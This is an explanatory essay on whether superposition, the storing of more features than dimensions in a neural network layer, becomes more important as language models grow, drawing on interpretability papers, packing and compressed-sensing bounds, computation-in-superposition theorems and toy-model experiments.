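# Does superposition become more important as AI models grow?

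## What superposition is and what "more important" could mean

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". The network assigns each feature a direction in a space of numbers, and once the features outnumber the dimensions, some of those directions have to overlap. The overlap reduces accuracy. It also complicates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs from its internal workings, because a researcher can no longer list what the network represents by going through the neurons one at a time.

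In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks that use superposition, and introduced most of the subject's vocabulary. They trace the idea to earlier work by Sanjeev Arora and others, who suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. The Anthropic team also asked what happens to superposition as networks grow, but left the question open. Answering it requires being clear about what is supposed to increase.

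### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such a vector to longitude and latitude, since it gives a position, but in a space with thousands of dimensions instead of two. Related words are close together in this space, and arithmetic on their vectors can be meaningful. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome.

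The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The model's width, written m, is the number of entries in the vector, and the model's depth is the number of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to that sum. The simplest such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream.

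Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Parameters are the weights, which stay fixed after training, and N is the number of parameters. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

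Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The space is therefore crowded even before the model represents any concept more abstract than a word.

### Features as directions

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates how a concept can be a direction. Suppose a network with three neurons processes many texts about cats, and the neurons' average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is an axis, these numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the direction from the origin to that point is a candidate for "cat".

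The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this picture. As Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it, the activation vector h for an input is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The vector wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the number fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the input, and n is the number of features. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the last step, from feature strengths to activations, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this arrangement. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step, while most other encodings would need several layers to decode. Researchers have found many concepts represented this way, including the language of a text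 and particular landmarks, but this does not establish that models represent everything this way.

There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude any chemical pattern that nobody has named, though AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, may well rely on one. They settled, loosely, on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition is a bigger problem for a question about scale, because if every feature gets its own neuron in a large enough network, then scale comes close to eliminating superposition by definition, at some unknown size. A safer definition is a property of the input that the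 network represents, usually along a direction, which leaves open whether any network ever gives it a neuron.

### Two features in one dimension

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m. A network can use these extra directions only if it can read the features back afterwards. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case exactly, which shows what reading them back requires.

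A model has to store two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number h. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The model can store only f₁ and always output 0 for f₂. The squared error is then 1 whenever f₂ is on, so it averages p. Or the model can store both features with opposite signs, as h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| f₁, f₂ | Probability at p = 0.01 | Stored number h | Values read back | Squared error |
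|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9801 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0099 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0099 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The scheme fails only when both features are on at once. That happens with probability p² and produces an error of 2, so the average error is 2p². At p = 0.01, this is 0.0002. Dropping one feature also uses a single dimension, but its average error is 0.01, which is fifty times as large.

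The improvement depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small share of features is active on any one input. When p reaches one half, the two options tie at 0.5, and above that sharing does more harm than dropping. Language seems to be far sparser than this. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models hold information about modestly famous people, including several members of their own team, whose names presumably account for far less than one token in a million.

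The ReLU matters just as much. If a linear formula reads the stored number h instead, its best estimate of either feature explains only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are, because h varies as much with f₂ as with f₁. The total error is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 at p = 0.01. Storing f₁ alone and guessing the average value for f₂ gives the same error, so sharing h has no benefit. More generally, the linear networks that Elhage and colleagues compare with their own never gain by representing more features than they have dimensions. In a transformer, the neurons of later layers can supply the nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues warn that this affects measurements of superposition, because a linear probe, the simple formula that researchers often fit to activations to test for a feature, can score badly on a feature that the network stores and can recover.

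With more features and more dimensions the bookkeeping is the same. To read feature i, take the inner product of h with the direction wᵢ. The result is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum adds the contributions of every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to wᵢ, and the resulting error is interference. For example, suppose three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If one feature is active, the other two readouts are −½, the ReLU sets them to zero, and recovery is perfect. If two features are active at full strength, each reads as ½. If all three are active at full strength, the directions cancel, h is zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

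The contributions from other features can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Because words like "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, the networks gave them overlapping directions. The presence of one word then raised the readout of the other, which is usually the right correction. Overlap between directions is therefore an imperfect guide to interference, which also depends on which features are active together.

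### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers proposed superposition largely to explain such neurons and often treat them as a sign of it, but the two do not always occur together.

If two neurons each represent one feature and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, one neuron computes (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the feature directions are still at right angles, there are no more features than dimensions, and reversing the rotation recovers both features exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition must be defined in terms of feature directions, whose inner products don't change under rotation, rather than neuron responses. A neuron may also look polysemantic only because it tracks a single property that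 the person inspecting it has no name for, like the hypothetical chemical pattern in AlphaFold.

The inference from superposition to polysemantic neurons is firmer. If an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features. A layer in which every neuron represented one feature would therefore have no superposition, but the model as a whole still could. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons (in many transformers, each MLP alone has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions). Even if every neuron represented one feature, the neurons would write their features into a stream too narrow to keep them all at right angles. The residual stream also has no natural axes, because one could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have the same model. It therefore makes little sense to ask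 whether its individual coordinates are polysemantic, but we can still ask whether it holds features in superposition.

### Three quantities that could grow

"Superposition becomes more important" has at least three readings, each with its own quantity.

Features per dimension is the number of features that the network represents divided by its width. Shi and colleagues call a version of it the packing degree, and they count a feature only if a stated kind of readout can recover it to a stated accuracy. The count therefore depends on the readout and the accuracy required. In the example with two features and one number, there are two features per dimension with a ReLU readout. A linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each feature, so neither feature counts under a stricter standard.

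Interference is the amount of error the packing causes. It depends on how large the overlaps are and on k, the number of features active on a typical input.

The benefit of superposition is how much worse the model would do, at the same width, if its features could not share dimensions. In the two-feature example it is 0.01 − 0.0002 = 0.0098. This is perhaps the closest of the three to what people ordinarily mean by "important", but it is the hardest to measure because it compares a real model with one that nobody has trained. Comparing the losses of small networks that show more and less superposition does not measure the benefit if the networks differ because of the sparsity of their data. As Elhage and colleagues note, changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses are not comparable.

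These quantities can move in different directions under ordinary assumptions. If one layer has width 1,000 and holds 10,000 features, and another has width 4,000 and holds 80,000, the wider layer has twice as many features per dimension (20 instead of 10). For n directions of unit length in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). This minimum is 0.0009 for the narrower layer and 0.00024 for the wider one. When n is much larger than m, the formula is close to 1/m, which is why Liu and colleagues find that squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to width even in a model that represents every feature it could. If both layers come near the minimum, the overlaps have random signs, and 20 other features are active at strength 1, the expected squared error of a linear readout is about 0.018 in the narrower layer and 0.005 in the wider one.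 The wider layer therefore has less interference despite holding more features per dimension. But if its inputs activate 80 other features instead of 20, its error rises to about 0.019.

In the same comparison, the benefit of sharing can rise or fall as the layer widens. Without sharing, each layer could keep only its m most common features, and the damage would depend on how much of the total activity comes from the rest. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a tenth as frequent as the most common, the features that would not fit account for about 24 percent of all activity in the narrow layer and 25 percent in the wide one. If frequency falls faster, as 1 divided by rank to the power 1.5, the shares are 1.7 percent and 0.9 percent. The benefit roughly follows these shares, provided that a nonlinear readout filters out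 most of the interference. In the steeper case, it therefore about halves while features per dimension double.

### Ways to grow, and two answers

"As models grow" is also imprecise, because a model can gain width, depth, neurons, experts or training data. Only added width enlarges the residual stream. The parameter count N is roughly proportional to the depth times m², where m is the width, so doubling the depth doubles N and leaves m unchanged, while doubling the width quadruples N. In practice, developers have increased both together. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, Liu and colleagues infer that N grew as m to the power 2.52, so a model with ten times the parameters was only about two and a half times as wide. The open models they examined go up to about 70 billion parameters. From there to 700 billion, they write, developers seem to have scaled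 models mainly by adding depth.

Making the MLPs larger adds neurons without widening the residual stream. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks on each token, so they can add neurons with little extra computation. More training data adds neither neurons nor residual stream dimensions, but it may let a model learn rarer features, which it must then represent with the neurons and dimensions it already has. A finding about one kind of growth does not necessarily apply to another, and it may hold for the residual stream but not for the neurons.

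Elhage and colleagues ask, "Should we expect superposition to go away if we just scale enough?" One view is that it stays or increases, because the supply of rare but useful features is practically inexhaustible and a larger model will use its extra dimensions to represent more of them. The rival view is that large models rely little on superposition. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gave this view its current form in an October 2026 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter post *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata argues that most neurons in larger language models have one central concept, and that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition.

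## What theory says about storing and computing features as width grows

The usual argument that larger models rely more on superposition is an argument about room:

1. A larger model learns more features.
2. Its width grows more slowly than its number of features.
3. Features per dimension therefore rise, and the model depends more on letting features share dimensions.

The second premise depends on how developers build models. Liu and colleagues give the relation between parameter count N and width m as N ∝ m^2.52 for the Chinchilla models, and they fitted an exponent of 2.51 to four families of open models. Width therefore grows roughly as N^0.4. A model with 100 times the parameters is about 6.2 times as wide (100^(1/2.52)). Its features per dimension rise only if it has learned more than 6.2 times as many features.

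| Growth in the number of features | Features, after a hundredfold rise in N | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N | 100 times as many | 16 times as many |
| In proportion to √N | 10 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| None | the same number | 6.2 times fewer |

The last row is realistic for a narrow task with a limited number of things to learn. General text contains so many rare names and facts that some growth seems likely, but growth in proportion to √N is only slightly faster than the break-even rate.

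The table also assumes that all of a model's features occupy the residual stream at the same point. Suppose instead that the features are spread evenly over the layers, and that each takes up room in the stream only near its own layer. N is roughly proportional to depth times m², so the larger model in this example is about 2.6 times as deep and 6.2 times as wide. If the total number of features grows in proportion to N, each layer holds 39 times as many, and features per dimension rise 6.2-fold instead of 16-fold. If the total grows in proportion to √N, features per dimension fall by nearly 40 percent. Whether features per dimension rise or fall can therefore depend on how long a feature stays in the stream, which the argument does not specify.

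### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

The counter-argument is that a rise in features per dimension need not put any strain on a model, because the room for features grows much faster than the width. Pick two directions at random in a space of m dimensions. Their inner product is a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√m. The chance that it exceeds some value μ falls off roughly as exp(−mμ²/2). Among n other directions, the expected number with an overlap above μ drops to about one when μ reaches

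√(2 ln n / m)

and this is therefore roughly the largest overlap that one random direction has with n others. The width m enters the formula directly, while n enters only through its logarithm. For 100,000 features at width 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the largest overlap is about 0.17. For 10 trillion features at width 8,192 it is about 0.085. Features per dimension have risen about nine-million-fold, from 130 to 1.2 billion, and the worst overlap has halved.

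The same formula gives the number of directions that fit under a fixed overlap limit. With a limit of 0.15, about 5,700 directions fit at width 768 and 32 million at width 1,536, because doubling the width squares the number. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove a stricter version in which every pair of directions must stay under the limit. This roughly doubles the width required for a given number of directions, but the number that fit still grows exponentially with width.

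Random directions are not the best possible arrangement, but there is a limit to how much better any other can be. The earlier minimum for the average squared overlap also sets a minimum for the largest overlap, known as the Welch bound:

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the matrix of inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when those m are equal, so it is at least n²/m. This sum also equals the sum of the squared inner products. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n(n − m)/m across the n(n − 1) remaining entries, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average squared overlap.

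When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, which is 0.036 at width 768 and 0.011 at width 8,192. Liu and colleagues connect this shrinking of overlaps with width to a loss that falls about as 1/m. The bound hardly changes as n increases further, so it is too low for very large n. Meeting it exactly requires every pair of directions to have the same overlap, which Liu and colleagues note is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, or about 34 million at width 8,192. Beyond that number, the smallest achievable overlap rises with n. A theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues use, implies that a better arrangement can reduce the width needed for a given overlap μ by a factor of at most order log(1/μ) compared with random directions.

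### Reading features back

Small overlaps between pairs of features are not enough for accurate readout, because several features are active at once and their contributions add up. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a short list of measurements. Here the long list is the n feature strengths, at most k of them non-zero, and the measurements are the m activations. The classical result is that a width m of order k log(n/k) suffices if the feature directions are suitable, and random directions work. The standard decoder finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. This requires solving an optimisation problem, which a neuron cannot do by taking a weighted sum.

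Garg and colleagues study the case where each feature must be readable by its own fixed weighted sum, to within an error ε, whichever k features are active. They prove that a width of order k² log n is enough to store n features this way, and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. For a fixed k, the number of storable features still grows exponentially with width, but the required width now grows nearly quadratically with k.

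The sufficient width follows from the packing result. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any readout, even if all their contributions have the same sign. A width proportional to (k/ε)² log n is enough to keep overlaps that small.

The necessary width is harder to prove, because a readout can use a different direction from the one that stores the feature. The proof uses the n × n matrix of every readout's response to every feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to respond to its own feature, and its rank is at most m, since the features are stored in m dimensions. Alon's theorem implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features and find a pair in each that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem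 about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of these shift its readout in the same direction, so an input that activates those k together produces an error above ε.

This worst case may be rare. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes the set of active features first, draws the feature directions at random, and studies how often the readouts fail. Contributions from different features then tend to cancel, and a width of order k log n is enough, even with a linear readout. For a billion features with 100 active at once, an error tolerance of one half and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula without noise gives a width of about 21,000. The random construction in the worst-case proof needs about 3.7 million. Raising the number of active features to 200 doubles the first width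 and quadruples the second.

Vompa's setting seems the closer of the two to a language model's ordinary performance, since training minimises the average loss rather than the worst-case loss. But it assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. This isn't true of trained networks, and the difference can help or hurt. The worst-case theorem is still relevant to unusual inputs, because at widths well below the quadratic requirement, a linear readout must fail on some combination of active features.

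Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not remove the nearly quadratic requirement. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if it separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a plain threshold on the weighted sum would separate them too. Sharing one dimension between two features had no benefit without a ReLU in the earlier example because that example counted total squared error, not whether each feature could be detected. With a billion features and a width of 21,000, a typical readout is off by about √(100/21,000), or 0.07, which is small enough to tell easily whether a particular feature is on. Squared and summed over a billion features, these errors come to nearly 5 million, while answering zero for every feature would produce an error of only 100. A ReLU with a negative bias removes nearly all of the small errors,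 but it also shrinks the readouts of the active features. It makes the stored features usable together without much changing how many can be told apart in the worst case.

Trained models may not be restricted to linear readouts. Vompa points out that transformers can implement iterative decoders over several layers, so they could in principle pack features more densely than a single weighted sum can read.

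When readout directions can differ from feature directions, the overlap between feature directions can be a misleading measure of interference. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and every feature is still readable. They start from nearly orthogonal directions and add the same large vector to each. The readouts are nearly orthogonal to the added vector, so it has little effect on them. Average overlap between feature directions would be high here, but interference would be small. The construction requires long vectors and fails if the feature and readout vectors all have length close to 1.

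### How many features are active at once

In all of these formulas, n appears inside a logarithm and k does not, so whether interference gets worse as models grow depends much less on how many features a model represents (n) than on how many are active at once (k).

Suppose first that every feature, old or new, is active on the same fraction p of inputs. Then k = pn, and k log(n/k) equals n·p·log(1/p), which is proportional to n. The number of features that can be recovered per dimension therefore has a fixed limit, and the exponential room in a wider layer does not raise it. If p is 1 percent, the limit is about 22 features per dimension times an unknown constant.

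It seems more plausible that the features a larger model adds are rarer than those a smaller model already had. Suppose again that a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, as word frequencies roughly are. The average number of active features then grows only as the logarithm of n. Let a model grow a hundredfold in parameters, with its width going from 1,000 to 6,200 and its features from 1 million to 100 million. This is the case in which features per dimension rise 16-fold, and the other two quantities behave quite differently:

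- The number of active features rises by about a third. The expected squared error of a linear readout, which is roughly k/m for random directions, falls to about a fifth of its former value. Even the worst-case requirement, k² log n, rises only 2.3-fold, against a 6.2-fold increase in width.
- The benefit of superposition hardly changes, since the features that would not fit without sharing account for 48 percent of all activity in the smaller model and 51 percent in the larger one.

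If frequency falls more steeply, as 1 divided by rank to the power 1.5, the benefit more than halves. The weak point of this calculation is k, because a larger model may also detect more in each text. That would raise k for common features as well as rare ones, and no theorem determines by how much.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer that only stores features passes along values already computed elsewhere. Most layers also have to compute new features from old ones, such as "this text is in French and mentions a dog" from its two parts. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more width than storing them.

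In their main task, the input is a list of features that are each on or off. Each version of the task names n pairs of these features, and the network must output the logical AND of each pair in a specified order. (An AND is on only if both of its inputs are on.) The proof relies on the number of possible tasks, since even with the pairs fixed, the outputs can come in n! orders. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a code in which each order stands for a different message. The sender transmits only the parameters of a network that computes the outputs in the right order. The receiver runs the network on every relevant input, works out the order, and reads the message. If the parameters took up fewer bits than the message, this would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. For almost all orders, then, the parameters need about log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂ n. The argument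 still works if the network is wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a chosen set of test inputs.

A fixed number of m × m weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, holds a number of bits proportional to m². If the network computes n features, n log n can therefore be at most of order m², which limits n to about m²/log m. For example, with a single square matrix at 8 bits per parameter, specifying a million ordered outputs requires a width of at least about 1,500, and specifying a billion requires at least about 60,000, which is about 39 times as wide. This limit doesn't apply to storage, because the number of features that fit grows exponentially with width. Going from a million stored features to a billion multiplies the required width by only about 1.5 if the number of active features stays fixed.

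Because the limit comes from counting bits, it applies to any activation function and any pattern of connections. It has other restrictions:

- It concerns a network design that can be set up for any task in the family. A trained language model computes one function, and a function with enough regularity could need far fewer parameters.
- It relies on the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters and errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit prove a weaker requirement of order n bits, so the limit loosens to about m² features.
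- Depth and precision are fixed. A deeper network has more parameters and can compute more.

To extend the result to language models, they suggest imagining one architecture trained on many different shufflings of the same text. The same counting argument would apply if sufficiently different shufflings always led to different functions, but they do not try to prove this.

For a whole network, the counting argument suggests a ceiling on computed features that is nearly proportional to the number of parameters, and Adler and Shavit conclude that parameter count is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. This bears on the first premise of the "larger models rely more" argument, because growth in proportion to N, the most favourable row for that argument, is close to the most that the bound would allow. Trained networks may fall well short of that ceiling. *Compressed Computation*,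 a 2025 paper that studies small networks on a related AND task, interprets the gap between storage and computation as a sign that models face strong pressure to use as few neurons as possible for each computation. That interpretation fits the arithmetic, but it is a claim about training, which the bound does not describe.

### How shared neurons can compute

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any specified list of n ANDs with about √n · log n neurons, which is within a factor of √(log n) of the minimum.

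In the simplest case, each input feature appears in only one AND. The construction assigns each AND a small random set of neurons and connects both of its inputs to all of them. Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Two ANDs may share a few neurons but are unlikely to share many. Averaging over each AND's set therefore dilutes the stray activity from other ANDs, and a threshold then removes the rest. The resulting outputs are exact, so errors don't build up when such layers are stacked. Features that appear in many ANDs would create too much stray activity, so the full construction handles them separately.

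The basic construction requires extreme sparsity, with only two inputs active at once. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log n, and k·2^k is already about 10,000 when k is 10. The construction shows that computing with shared neurons is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much a real layer could compute with dozens of features active.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a different version of the task, in which a single layer must make the AND of every pair of its inputs readable. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would take 499,500 neurons. Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.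 Other active inputs sometimes set off the same neurons, but this adds little to the average if few inputs are active.

If the inputs arrive on separate dimensions, the width needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of their number. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem gives a width of about the square root of their number, times logarithmic factors. In both cases the inputs are on or off, the number of active ones stays fixed, and the results hold for sufficiently large networks. That last condition is a serious one, because the first result involves the eighth power of a logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With the unknown constants set to 1, the first result gives a width of almost 100 million neurons for 1,000 inputs, about 200 times as many as giving every pair of inputs its own neuron.

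Shi and colleagues explain that these widths don't contradict Adler and Shavit's limit because the tasks differ. The widths look too small because the number of pairs is about half the square of the number of inputs, so a width equal to the square root of the number of inputs is only about the fourth root of the number of outputs. But computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute or in what order. The readout selects a particular AND, and its directions aren't counted in the width.

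Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable without any training. Finding that a combination of features can be read from a layer therefore does not show that the model learned to compute it or uses it. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron, so it cannot individually pick out all of an exponentially large set of features, even if each one is readable.

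For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that clean up errors. They argue that a network of width m can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, even if the circuit's depth grows as a fixed power of the width. The table compares these rates for a layer that widens from 1,000 to 6,200, as in a hundredfold increase in N. The second row omits logarithmic factors.

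| What sets the number of features | Rate | Features in the layer | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension for each feature | m | 6.2 times as many | unchanged |
| Imitating deep sparse circuits (a construction) | m^1.5 | 16 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| Computing ordered lists of ANDs (an upper limit) | m²/log m | 31 times as many | 4.9 times as many |
| Storing nearly orthogonal directions | exponential in m | no practical limit | no practical limit |

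If computation limits how many features a layer can handle, features per dimension can still rise with width, but only by a factor of a few, not by millions. The layer would then run out of parameters long before it ran out of directions.

### Katta's argument from the shape of models

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that two popular beliefs cannot both be true given scaling laws. The first is that superposition fully explains how models represent features. The second is that features are universal, meaning that two models trained on the same data to the same loss learn the same features.

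His argument compares two transformers with the same number of parameters. Model B is twice as wide as model A and has a quarter of the layers, so depth times m² is the same for both. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found that performance depends only weakly on such changes of shape, so Katta assumes that the two models have the same loss and, by universality, the same features. If these features are divided evenly among the layers, each layer of B has four times as many as a layer of A but is only twice as wide, so B has twice as many features per dimension. Katta argues that more superposition requires sparser features, but sparsity is a property of the data, and both models were trained on the same data. He concludes that one of the two beliefs must be wrong.

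Compressed sensing gives a minimum width for a given sparsity, and so a maximum number of features per dimension. The contradiction arises because Katta's formula treats that maximum as the actual number. For features active on 1 percent of inputs, the formula gives about 22 features per dimension. If 22 is only a rough upper limit, one model can have 5 features per dimension and another 10, even with the same features and the same sparsity.

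The even division of features among layers is also doubtful, because the residual stream carries features forward. If most features stay in the stream once a layer has written them, the last layers of both models hold nearly the same set. Model B then has half as many features per dimension as model A, whereas Katta's count gives it twice as many. Equal loss is also weak evidence that the models have equal numbers of features, since a model with four times as many layers has room for intermediate steps that don't fit in a shallower one.

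These objections leave some of the tension unresolved. If Katta's count per layer is right, B has four times as many active features in each layer and only twice the width, so the squared error of a linear readout should be about twice as large. B could offset this larger error elsewhere, and one could look for the error by training models of both shapes.

Katta suggests that one solution might be for the number of features in a layer to grow as m² at a given sparsity, which he expects would require a completely new compression scheme. Adler and Shavit's limit grows at almost that rate, and their construction comes close to the limit using ordinary overlapping directions. Doubling the width then allows nearly four times as many computed features per layer, almost exactly what model B requires.

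## Experiments on small trained networks

The theorems above limit what a layer of a given width could store or compute, but trained networks may fall well short of those limits. Experiments on small networks trained on artificial data can show how close they get. The experimenter chooses the features, their number and how often each one is active, all of which are unknown for a language model. The experimenter can then vary the width while holding the rest fixed.

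### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to copy a list of numbers through a layer too narrow to hold it:

1. The input is a list of n feature strengths. Each is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. An m × n matrix W compresses the list x into m numbers, h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i.
3. To read feature i back, the network takes the inner product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU.
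4. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of the readouts, each multiplied by that feature's importance, a weight that the experimenter sets in advance.

Training adjusts only W and the biases. The setup doesn't fix how many features the network represents, but we can count them after training because the length of wᵢ is close to 1 if feature i is represented and close to 0 if it is dropped.

In the first experiment, a network compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. A network without the ReLU did this however rarely the features were active. With the ReLU, the network represented more features as they became rarer, because fewer inputs then activated several features at once, as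 in the earlier two-feature example. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs with opposite directions, and the more important ones followed. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, the pattern looked the same on a larger scale.

The outcome depends on importance as well as sparsity. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features with importance 1 and I, each active with probability p. Ignoring biases, dropping the second feature gives an average loss of Ip/3. Storing the two in opposite directions gives an average loss of (1 + I)p²/6, because whenever both are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature if p is below 2I/(1 + I). A feature one tenth as important as its partner should share the dimension only if p is below about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues trained ten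 networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found abrupt boundaries between dropping a feature, sharing the dimension and giving the feature the whole dimension.

The experiment most relevant to scale used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The network arranged its features in small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, with each group at right angles to the others. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model. Sparsity determined how many features the network represented per dimension. As long as there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features represented, so features per dimension stayed the same as the network widened.

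In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the narrow layer, which turned its coordinates into neurons. As features became rarer, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several, but the same network could contain both kinds of neuron. Finding many neurons that each represent one feature therefore does not rule out superposition in the rest of the layer. In another experiment, they looked for the small input changes that did the most damage to the output. The network's vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

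### Storing examples instead of features

These networks received new random inputs at every training step. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues instead trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of examples. They used 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and a two-dimensional layer so they could plot the result.

With a small training set, the network stored each training example as if it were a feature. The examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon, while the feature directions were scattered with no clear shape. With more than about 5,000 examples, the network instead represented five of the true features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Between these two regimes, the loss on new inputs rose before it fell as the training set grew.

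Two outside researchers repeated the experiment. Marius Hobbhahn found the same pattern with a tenth as many features. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Jermyn then varied the sparsity and found that the switch came once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times, or about 10,000 examples at p = 0.001. The rule was less exact in wider networks. He also found that when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of the five features.

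If something like the ten-occurrence rule holds for language models, the number of features a model can learn depends on its training data as well as its width. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the number of features that occur at least ten times grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. This would support the premise that larger models learn more features, since developers usually train them on more text, but a two-dimensional network is weak evidence about language models.

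### Weak and strong superposition

The 2022 experiments varied the amount of superposition by changing the sparsity, which also changes the task. Liu and colleagues kept the data the same and instead varied weight decay, a term that normally shrinks a network's weights a little at every training step. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors of the rarer features to zero and left about m features represented, which they call weak superposition. Negative weight decay pushed every vector towards length 1, so the network represented nearly all n features, which they call strong superposition.

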